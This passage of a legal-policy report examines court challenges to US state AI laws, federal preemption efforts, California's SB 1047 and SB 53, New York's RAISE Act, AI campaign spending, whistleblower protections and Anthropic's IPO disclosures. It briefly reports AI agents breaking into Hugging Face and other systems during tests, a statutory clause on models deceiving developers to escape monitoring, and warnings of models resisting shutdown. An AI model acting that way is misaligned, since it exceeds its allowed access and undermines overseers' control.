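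xAI makes a similar argument against Colorado's AI law. The law required developers to summarise on their websites how they manage foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, and to notify the attorney general within 90 days if they found that a system had caused it or received a credible report that it had. xAI contends that it could not write these disclosures without adopting the state's contested idea of fairness, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations*.

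A developer could attack California's SB 53 in the same way, since experts disagree about how likely catastrophic risks are. It could cite *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), in which the Ninth Circuit blocked a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because most regulators doubted that it causes cancer. But SB 53 lets developers write their own safety frameworks instead of prescribing a warning, and the incidents they report are events rather than opinions. The statute also defines catastrophic risk partly by physical measures, such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, so a company can discuss it without taking sides in a political dispute.

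California probably has the better argument on incident reports, but the frameworks are more vulnerable to challenge. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a requirement that companies assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content. California would have to persuade the judges that assessing whether a model can help build a weapon is different from assessing whether content is harmful to children. Legislators elsewhere can reduce the risk of a similar ruling by asking for test results, dates and computing power instead of opinions.

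The Ninth Circuit may soon have to apply these cases to AI, in xAI's challenge to California's law on training data.

### xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI law

Colorado's 2024 statute, SB24-205, covered AI systems that substantially influence decisions such as hiring, school admissions and health care. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including unintended effects that harm a protected group more than others. It exempted the use of AI "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

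xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, in federal court on 9 April 2026, before the law was due to take effect on 30 June. It called the statute an attempt to "embed the State's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems", as quoted in Mealey's' *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act* (2026). National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) sets out the steps. To comply, xAI would have to retrain or constrain its Grok model, which would change the model's answers. Because Colorado forbade some unequal treatment and allowed other kinds, xAI argued, the state was favouring a viewpoint.

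xAI could rely on another Colorado case, *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that the state could not make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. Colorado's best reply was that it was regulating decisions about jobs and medical care, and not Grok's opinions. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Court explained that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring regulates conduct, even though an employer must take down a "White Applicants Only" sign to obey it. That answer works well for software that ranks job applicants. It works less well for a general chatbot, whose developer may have to change answers to many other questions in order to fix the ranking.

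The Justice Department moved to join xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI law on 24 April, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Citing the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, the department alleged that Colorado was making companies correct unintended differences between races and sexes while excusing deliberate discrimination meant to increase diversity (Justice Department, 2026).

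The department's strongest precedent is probably *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), which ended race-conscious university admissions. Colorado could answer that federal employment law has restricted unintended discrimination for more than fifty years, and that a duty of reasonable care is not a quota. The department's argument has little bearing on catastrophic risk, because a law on biological weapons or escaped AI agents does not classify anyone by race. Opponents of such a law would have to rely on arguments about speech and commerce.

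### How Colorado's law changed without a ruling

A magistrate judge halted enforcement of Colorado's AI law on 27 April at the joint request of xAI and Weiser (Squire Patton Boggs, *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall*, 2026). In the motion, which StateScoop (2026) quoted, Weiser said he would not write rules until the legislative session ended or enforce the law until the rules were complete. The magistrate did not decide any of the constitutional claims, although headlines such as NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado’s New AI Law* (2026) made the pause sound like a win on the merits.

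Brett Shumate, who heads the Justice Department's Civil Division, gave xAI's lawsuit too much credit when he wrote, as NTD reported, that Colorado had "immediately caved". Governor Jared Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the law in 2024, and his working group published a much narrower draft on 17 March 2026, three weeks before xAI sued. Squire Patton Boggs attributed the rewrite partly to pressure from the Trump administration. The suit and the June deadline probably helped people who already wanted a weaker law.

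On 14 May Polis signed a replacement law that relies mainly on notices to consumers (McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux*, 2026). It also delayed the law again, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group. EPIC objected that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. xAI kept the right to ask for an injunction once Colorado had finished its rules.

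xAI therefore escaped most of the original law without proving that any part of it was unconstitutional. Other states can still pass similar statutes, but their lawyers have no Colorado ruling to rely on.

### Minnesota's ban on AI-generated nude images

xAI's next challenge shows how much depends on temporary orders. Since 1 August 2026 Minnesota had prohibited companies from letting users make realistic nude images of identifiable people from ordinary photographs. The penalties run to $500,000 per violation. xAI argued that the ban was content-based and overbroad, meaning that it covered too much lawful expression along with the abuse, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026). The Justice Department again supported the company, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported.

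Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI an injunction on 4 September. He found that the company had waited about three months before suing and had not shown irreparable harm. He also found that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State", according to CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit*. The Eighth Circuit put the law on hold on 2 October while xAI's challenge continued (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)).

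The ban had passed the state Senate unanimously, with one vote against it in the House, so broad legislative support does not protect a law that restricts what a model can produce. Legislators who want to stop AI from helping to build weapons would be wise to define the prohibited assistance precisely, because a ban on all "dangerous" answers would also cover chemistry lessons.

### Why a presidential order cannot override state law

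President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. He told the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be challenging state AI laws, asked the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous, and restricted some federal funds for states with those laws.

Trump could not repeal those state laws himself. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, state law gives way to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, and an executive order is none of these. *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) is a useful precedent for the states. President George W. Bush had directed state courts to follow an International Court of Justice ruling about foreign prisoners, citing a treaty and his power over foreign affairs. Even with that support, the Supreme Court held that his memorandum did not bind Texas, and Trump has no AI statute or treaty to cite.

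The task force, which Attorney General Pam Bondi created on 9 January 2026 (Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026)), therefore has to persuade judges that each state law conflicts with something other than the order. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, by Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, suggests that the Colorado intervention could be the start of an effort to preempt state laws through lawsuits. This method is slow because each victory removes one law on one ground. In both Colorado and Minnesota, the department also joined a legal challenge that xAI had started.

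Bondi's successor, Todd Blanche, merged the group into a new Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October. The task force took over the group's staff and open matters, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. Much of its work concerns criminals and foreign governments that misuse AI, but its duties include coordinating the department's own civil suits (National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)), so the suits against states may continue.

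In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, Broadband Breakfast reported. EPIC's claim is slightly too broad, because a binding federal regulation can displace a conflicting state law if Congress gave the agency the power to issue it. But a policy statement is not binding. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's bare claim, in the preamble to a rule, that federal law displaced state suits over drug warnings.

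### Conditions on federal money

Trump's order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the money left over in a $42 billion broadband programme after states have paid to build networks. The administration can cite *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), in which the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 per cent of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. The Court found that the condition was clear, related to road safety and not coercive.

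Congress wrote the condition in *Dole*, but it did not mention AI laws when it created the broadband programme in 2021. In *San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), the Ninth Circuit held that the president could not withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers, because Congress had not authorised him to. The administration's best answer is that the broadband statute gives officials some discretion over how states use leftover money. A judge would still ask how a rule about chatbots or frontier models relates to rural internet access.

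A funding condition that may be unconstitutional can still work if a state repeals its law to avoid losing the money. The White House can also discourage a bill without withholding money, which leaves courts no funding decision to review. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's bill on frontier AI. The bill then died in the state Senate.

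### Interstate commerce after the pork case

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause.

xAI made two arguments under it. Colorado's law applied to any covered system that affected even one resident, wherever the developer built it, so xAI said the state was regulating conduct beyond its borders. It also said the law failed the test in *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a judge can strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

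*National Pork Producers v. Ross* badly weakened the first argument. The producers argued that California's restrictions on pork sales would change farming across the country, but the Supreme Court refused to strike down a law merely because it had large effects in other states. The Court left open how judges should treat a law that directly regulates transactions entirely outside the state.

The *Pike* test survived but was weakened. Five justices thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden on commerce, but one of them, Barrett, voted against the producers because she thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections to cruelty. Two other justices shared her view that judges could not make that comparison. An AI safety law might be easier for judges to assess, since deaths and property damage are easier to compare with compliance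 costs, but the state could also claim greater benefits from the law.

An AI company could argue that its position is worse than a pig farmer's, since it trains one model for the whole country. The state can reply that developers already vary their services by location and age. That reply works for age checks and for reports filed with one state, but not for a rule that requires approval before training, because a developer cannot train the Colorado part of a model separately. Such a rule would be safest from this challenge in California, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters.

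The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, has produced figures on the burden of state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites its count of 131 such laws enacted in 2025 and its estimate that overriding state rules would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that saving is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI. Even if the estimate is right, it is of limited use in court, because a judge reviewing one state's law needs to know what that law costs.

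### No federal preemption statute yet

Congress could settle much of the dispute over state AI laws by preempting them. It can do so expressly, or by regulating a field so thoroughly that it leaves no room for state law. Federal law also overrides state law if a company cannot obey both, or if the state law obstructs Congress's purpose. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a statute that broadly preempted state AI laws.

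In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 two House members proposed a three-year ban on state laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). The narrower FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not accepted her plan to make the act a minimum standard for state laws.

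If federal law set a floor that states could exceed, a court might have to decide which of two rules is stricter. For example, a state might require an annual outside audit, while federal law required faster incident reports but no audit. At a debate on 1 December, CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, argued for a harmonised national approach. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wanted Congress to adopt the strongest state protections and let ordinary conflict preemption resolve direct contradictions (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Butler's approach would suit safety advocates better, provided Congress started from the strongest state laws.

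### Anthropic's case against the Defense Department

Developers also make constitutional arguments against the federal government. In early 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on military use of its models, including their use for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued, alleging among other things that the department was punishing it for its public position. A federal judge granted a preliminary injunction. *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) describes the label as overbroad and retaliatory.

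In a First Amendment retaliation claim, the plaintiff must show that it engaged in protected speech and that the government took harmful action because of it. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court extended this protection to government contractors. The government can still win by showing that it would have taken the same action regardless of the speech. The Defense Department can argue that it may choose its suppliers and cannot depend on a company that decides which missions its software will support. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a weaker one for using a label that discourages other contractors from dealing with Anthropic.

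The injunction gives other AI developers some protection if officials punish them for publicly defending their safety limits. The same doctrine would protect a company that publicly opposed safety rules and then faced a vindictive investigation. However, the order was preliminary and did not establish that AI companies have a constitutional right to set safety limits. It also left the military free to stop buying Anthropic's products.

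Anthropic got relief from the court quickly because it asked for a preliminary order. Wilf-Townsend contrasts this with the *New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which had passed 1,300 docket entries without nearing a resolution. He argues that judges become less willing to rule against companies as those companies invest more during a long case. By that reasoning, a developer that gets a safety law suspended early may be harder to regulate later, even if the state eventually wins.

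### Whether the government has a duty to protect

So far, the Constitution has served to block government action on AI. Some advocates want to use it to require action, arguing that a state violates its citizens' right to life when it lets companies build something deadly. This argument is unlikely to succeed under American law.

The leading case is *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989). County social workers in Wisconsin had received repeated reports that a man was beating his son, Joshua, but they left the boy with him. When Joshua was four, his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the Due Process Clause limits what a state does to people but does not require it to protect them from private violence. AI developers are also private parties, so the ruling applies directly to harm they cause.

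Courts recognise an exception for people in state custody, and many federal appeal courts recognise another when officials create the danger. An advocate might say that the federal government creates the danger by promoting AI and attacking state safety laws. A similar argument failed in *Juliana v. United States* (2020), in which young people said the government had worsened climate change by supporting fossil fuels. The Ninth Circuit accepted that there was evidence of this, but held that judges could not design and supervise a national energy plan.

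State constitutions offer a little more. In *Held v. Montana* (2024), Montana's highest court ruled for sixteen young people under the state's guarantee of a clean and healthful environment. California's constitution lists "pursuing and obtaining safety" among people's inalienable rights, but its courts have not interpreted those words as creating a general duty to regulate dangerous businesses.

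European law is more promising. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women complained that weak climate policy exposed them to deadly heatwaves. The European Court of Human Rights held, by sixteen votes to one, that Switzerland had violated their right to private and family life by failing to set adequate limits on emissions and missing its own earlier target. The judges let the association bring the claim, but rejected four individual claims because the women who brought them had not shown that climate change affected them intensely enough.

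Claimants in an AI case could also sue through an association, but they would have trouble with the evidence. The court in the climate case relied on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and on commitments states had made under climate treaties. Experts have no comparable consensus on the probability of an AI catastrophe, and no treaty sets a limit on AI that a government could breach.

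*Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) may be a better precedent for AI. Methane exploded at a rubbish dump in Istanbul and killed 39 people who lived beside it, two years after experts had warned the authorities. The European Court of Human Rights held that the right to life requires states to regulate dangerous activities, including through licensing and supervision. A claimant could argue that frontier AI development is such an activity and cite the developers' own warnings. But the experts in Istanbul had identified a specific hazard at a specific place, and the court ruled after people had died.

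As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have brought a claim of this kind over frontier AI in the United States or at the European court. Human rights claims about governments' own use of algorithms have had more success. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped the Netherlands from using SyRI, a system that searched personal data for signs of welfare fraud, because it violated the right to private life.

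The European Court of Human Rights has no power over the United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based. Britain is a more realistic target, since it belongs to the European human rights convention and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A claimant would ordinarily have to try the British courts first, but the Human Rights Act 1998 excludes claims that the government failed to propose a new law or that Parliament failed to pass one. The claimant could still challenge how officials use their existing powers over AI companies. A complaint that Britain needs a new statute would probably have to go to the European court, which can find a violation but cannot write the statute itself. After the court ruled against Switzerland over its climate policy in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Swiss parliament declared that the country had already done enough.

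## Pressure inside legislatures and companies

Legislators usually write AI laws after long negotiations with the companies those laws would bind. In US states, sponsors of frontier AI bills have repeatedly dropped the strictest provisions, and some companies that opposed the early versions have accepted the later ones.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. Outside auditors would have checked compliance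 every year, and data centres would have had to verify the identity of customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

In August 2024, Wiener dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models from his bill and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic had asked for several of the changes, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, and OpenAI argued that frontier safety should be left to Congress. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter supporting the bill. The legislature passed it, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

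Newsom then asked for advice from a group of experts co-led by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had criticised SB 1047. In June 2025 the group recommended public disclosure, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener already had a narrower bill, SB 53, before the legislature, and he expanded it to reflect these recommendations. Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

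SB 53 kept SB 1047's computing threshold, written safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. Wiener dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, the shutdown requirement, the annual audits and the identity checks. He also limited the heaviest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. Meta, which had fought SB 1047, called SB 53 a positive step. OpenAI did not endorse it, and asked Newsom to treat companies that followed European or federal rules as complying with California's.

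The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks its own safety plan. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The fine alone will not deter a developer of that size, but a public finding that it broke its plan might deter it, because private plaintiffs could cite the finding.

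The compromise also left a gap in incident reporting. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. It must also report when a model deceives it to escape monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI could argue that it had nothing to report unless the deception clause applied. The break-in would have fallen more easily under SB 1047, which would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

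### New York and the audit bills

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, written by Assembly member Alex Bores, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it that December only after legislators accepted amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Two other California bills in 2025 dealt with outside checks, which Wiener had given up. Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have let developers seek voluntary certification from state-approved private bodies and given certified developers a defence against some injury claims. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and follow independence rules. The table describes SB 813 as introduced.

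| Bill | Main duties | Threshold | Penalties | Private right to sue | Company positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Reasonable care, shutdown capability, annual audit, incident reports | 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Up to 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat violations | No | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed; Anthropic gave qualified support |
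| SB 53 (signed 2025) | Published safety framework, incident reports | 10^26 operations; most duties need $500 million in revenue | Up to $1 million per violation | Only for whistleblowers | Anthropic endorsed; OpenAI wanted federal or European compliance to count |
| RAISE Act, as passed | Safety protocol, incident reports, no release of unreasonably risky models | Mainly $100 million spent on computation | Up to $10 million, then $30 million | No | Industry groups opposed |
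| RAISE Act, as signed | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours, a state oversight office | Mainly $500 million in revenue | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No | OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support but wanted a federal law |
| SB 813 (2025) | Voluntary certification by approved private bodies | Any developer that applies | Loss of certification | No; certified developers gain a defence | A nonprofit, Fathom, sponsored it |

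To get outside inspection, advocates may have to accept legal protection for developers in return. SB 813 would have given certified developers a legal defence that uncertified ones lacked, which they could have used in a lawsuit brought by a bereaved family. Whether that concession is worthwhile depends on how strict the certifiers are, and a developer that can choose its certifier has a reason to pick a lenient one. AB 1405's independence rules were meant to address the same problem in auditing.

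None of these bills would have let the public sue over a violation, so an attorney general without the staff or the will to enforce them could have left them unused. This is one reason the nonprofits in California turned to the Unfair Competition Law.

### The Senate vote on a moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the provision so that a state's access to federal broadband money depended on compliance. Republican governors and attorneys general from both parties objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn, whose state of Tennessee has a law protecting musicians from AI imitations, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for such laws and for child safety. She withdrew from the deal a day later because she thought the exceptions were too weak.

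The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz voted for removal once he knew he had lost. The vote still matters to advocates because the coalition that defeated the moratorium brought together people who wanted to protect children, musicians and the powers of the states, and few of them were thinking about catastrophic risk.

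### Campaign money and the 2026 midterms

In August 2025, technology investors and executives formed Leading the Future, a network of political committees. They modeled it on Fairshake, a committee that cryptocurrency companies had used to spend heavily against their critics in 2024. According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), the network has one affiliate for Democrats, another for Republicans and a nonprofit arm that can pay for issue advertisements without naming its donors. The network wants light federal rules that override state laws.

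Its main rival, Public First, supports stricter regulation. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reported that Leading the Future had $125 million and Public First Action had $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Much of the money behind AI safety candidates therefore came from a company that the rules would bind. Even a sincere legislator who owes a seat partly to Anthropic's money may find it harder to vote for a rule that Anthropic dislikes.

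The biggest contest between Leading the Future and Public First was Bores's campaign for a New York House seat. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost the Democratic primary in June, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Both networks then grew cautious. According to HR NEWS's summary of an analysis by The Intercept, they had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

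By NDTV Profit's count, Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 won. Leading the Future had the higher win rate, but many of its candidates held safe seats and had said little about AI. Several of its riskier choices failed. It or closely linked committees spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* gives the higher of two published totals. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had withdrawn a further $25 million donation to the network in September, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

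Democrats won a majority in the House. From January 2027, their committees will be able to subpoena AI companies without the president's consent, and Senator Ed Markey has promised executives a flood of subpoenas (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Wiener won a House seat, as did Manny Rutinel, one of the legislators behind Colorado's AI law. Donald Trump can still veto bills, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The new House is therefore better placed to block preemption and investigate companies than to pass a licensing law for frontier models.

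It is also unclear what voters wanted. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. But winning candidates in Texas, Ohio and elsewhere campaigned largely against data centres, which many residents blame for higher electricity bills. The research group Social Change Lab found a similar pattern in a 2026 trial with 3,467 British adults. Environmental damage did the most to make participants willing to act on AI, and human extinction did the least. Advocates who fear catastrophe have gained a sympathetic House partly because of complaints about data centres, and they will have to persuade its members to regulate AI models too.

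### Britain and the European Union

Advocates outside the United States have found that a government can let a promise to legislate lapse without a vote. Britain's Labour Party promised in 2024 to put binding rules on the few companies that build the most powerful models. More than 100 parliamentarians later backed such rules at the urging of the campaign group ControlAI, but the government's published plans in September 2026 still contained no frontier AI bill. The European Union passed the AI Act in 2024. Its duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that July postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act's separate rules for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and they matter more to people worried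 about catastrophe because they require safety testing for the most capable models.

### Legal protection for whistleblowers

Legislators and attorneys general often depend on employees to tell them what a company is doing. American law protects many employees who report a crime or fraud, but gives much less protection to those who report a danger that no law forbids. California's Labor Code, for example, bars employers from punishing workers who tell the government or a manager about a suspected violation of law, but a researcher who believes that a lawful training run could end in disaster has no violation to report.

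SB 53 fills part of this gap. It protects employees who report company activities that they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell whoever made the report each month what they have done about it. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees.

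The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors and engineers who train models may not be covered, even if they notice something alarming. The protection also doesn't cover warnings to journalists or posts on social media. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would extend federal protection to people who report AI security vulnerabilities or dangers to public safety.

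Whistleblowers can also use federal securities law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of public companies who report suspected fraud on shareholders, so it has covered Anthropic's staff since the company listed in November 2026. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can pay a whistleblower 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects in a large case. The Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018) that Dodd-Frank protects employees from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. To use these laws, a safety researcher would have to present the danger as something the company had concealed from investors.

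### OpenAI's exit agreements

Contracts can silence employees even when a statute protects them. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and told them they could lose their vested equity if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and expected to lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, but Piper then published company documents that contained it and had his signature on them. OpenAI released former employees from the promise and said it would not take back anyone's vested shares.

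In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that barred criticism, and to let employees go public with their concerns when no adequate internal process existed. In July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to give up their right to whistleblower awards and to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to regulators. OpenAI replied that its policies protected such disclosures and that it had already changed its exit terms.

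An SEC rule prohibits anyone, including private companies, from obstructing reports to the agency. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over exit agreements that made employees waive whistleblower awards. No public finding against OpenAI seems to have followed the complaint. Press coverage, rather than SEC action, produced the main concession within days.

### The July letter and the autumn resignations

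In July 2026 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated research could speed up AI development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow the whole field. The published copy has 1,171 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan.

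Senior people could sign the letter because it required little of their employers. The signers requested tools for a future slowdown, but didn't call for a pause or threaten to strike. The letter is therefore a weak demand, but it is useful as evidence, because a company that tells a legislature such tools are unnecessary can now expect to be asked why its chief scientist requested them.

Jacob Coxon went further on 8 September, when he quit Anthropic and left the industry. He had worked at OpenAI until earlier that year, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts received more than 100 million views, according to *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026). Several safety researchers had resigned from leading companies in the preceding months, including Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February. This time, important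 colleagues who were staying publicly agreed with the researcher who left, as *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) pointed out.

Coxon's case also shows how narrow SB 53's protection is. Financial Express' *'I resigned from Anthropic'* (2026) described his job as training new models on large amounts of data, which probably does not count as risk assessment. He also gave his warning on X. If he had stayed and Anthropic had dismissed him for the same posts, the statute would probably not have helped him.

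Employees at OpenAI, Meta and Google discussed Coxon's posts in encrypted chats and at private dinners, and some urged their executives to pause development, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). One group calls itself the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. Altman told OpenAI's employees that week that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and on 12 September Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for a slower pace. The timing suggests Coxon's resignation had some influence. But the summer's break-ins had already given Amodei a reason to write, and he may have begun the essay before Coxon left.

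### What a stock market listing adds

A company that sells shares to the public must describe its risks in a registration statement and file regular reports after listing. Anthropic filed its statement in October 2026, sold shares at $83 each to raise $81.3 billion, and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, 93 of the document's 335 pages cover risk. Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", of models that might resist shutdown, and of new models arriving too quickly for it to evaluate them.

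The warnings may be long without being candid. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi complained that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated aligning AI with human wishes as a routine engineering matter. Lawyers also write risk sections partly to protect the company, since an investor who was warned has trouble claiming to have been misled.

Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue over a false or misleading statement in the registration document without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Damages generally depend on how far the shares have fallen below the offering price. If Anthropic's shares fell from the offering price of $83 to $50, the loss would be $33 a share, or about $32 billion on the 980 million shares sold. While the shares trade above $83, buyers have almost nothing to claim. Under *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023),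 buyers also have to show that their shares came from the registered offering. That could be difficult, because Anthropic let employees sell some of their existing shares from the first day.

For statements outside the registration document, investors usually need to prove fraud, meaning the company knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. On listing day Amodei pledged that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A judge might find that pledge too vague to mislead anyone. A precise claim, such as having completed a particular test before release, would be much easier to disprove.

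Companies can also be sued for presenting something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In a 2021 case against Google's parent, Alphabet, the Ninth Circuit let investors sue because the company had warned of security flaws in general terms after discovering a real one. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* quotes Anthropic's summary of its risks, which refers to models that "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". Anthropic had already disclosed its models' break-ins during tests, which is a good defence, but investors could challenge that wording if the company kept any later incident quiet.

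Securities laws protect investors' money, not the public. If a company hid a dangerous test result and its share price never fell, shareholders would have little to recover. Still, the threat of shareholder suits gives the company's lawyers a reason to insist that executives describe safety work accurately. Advocates can also compare each securities filing with what the company tells legislators.

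### What control of Anthropic prevents

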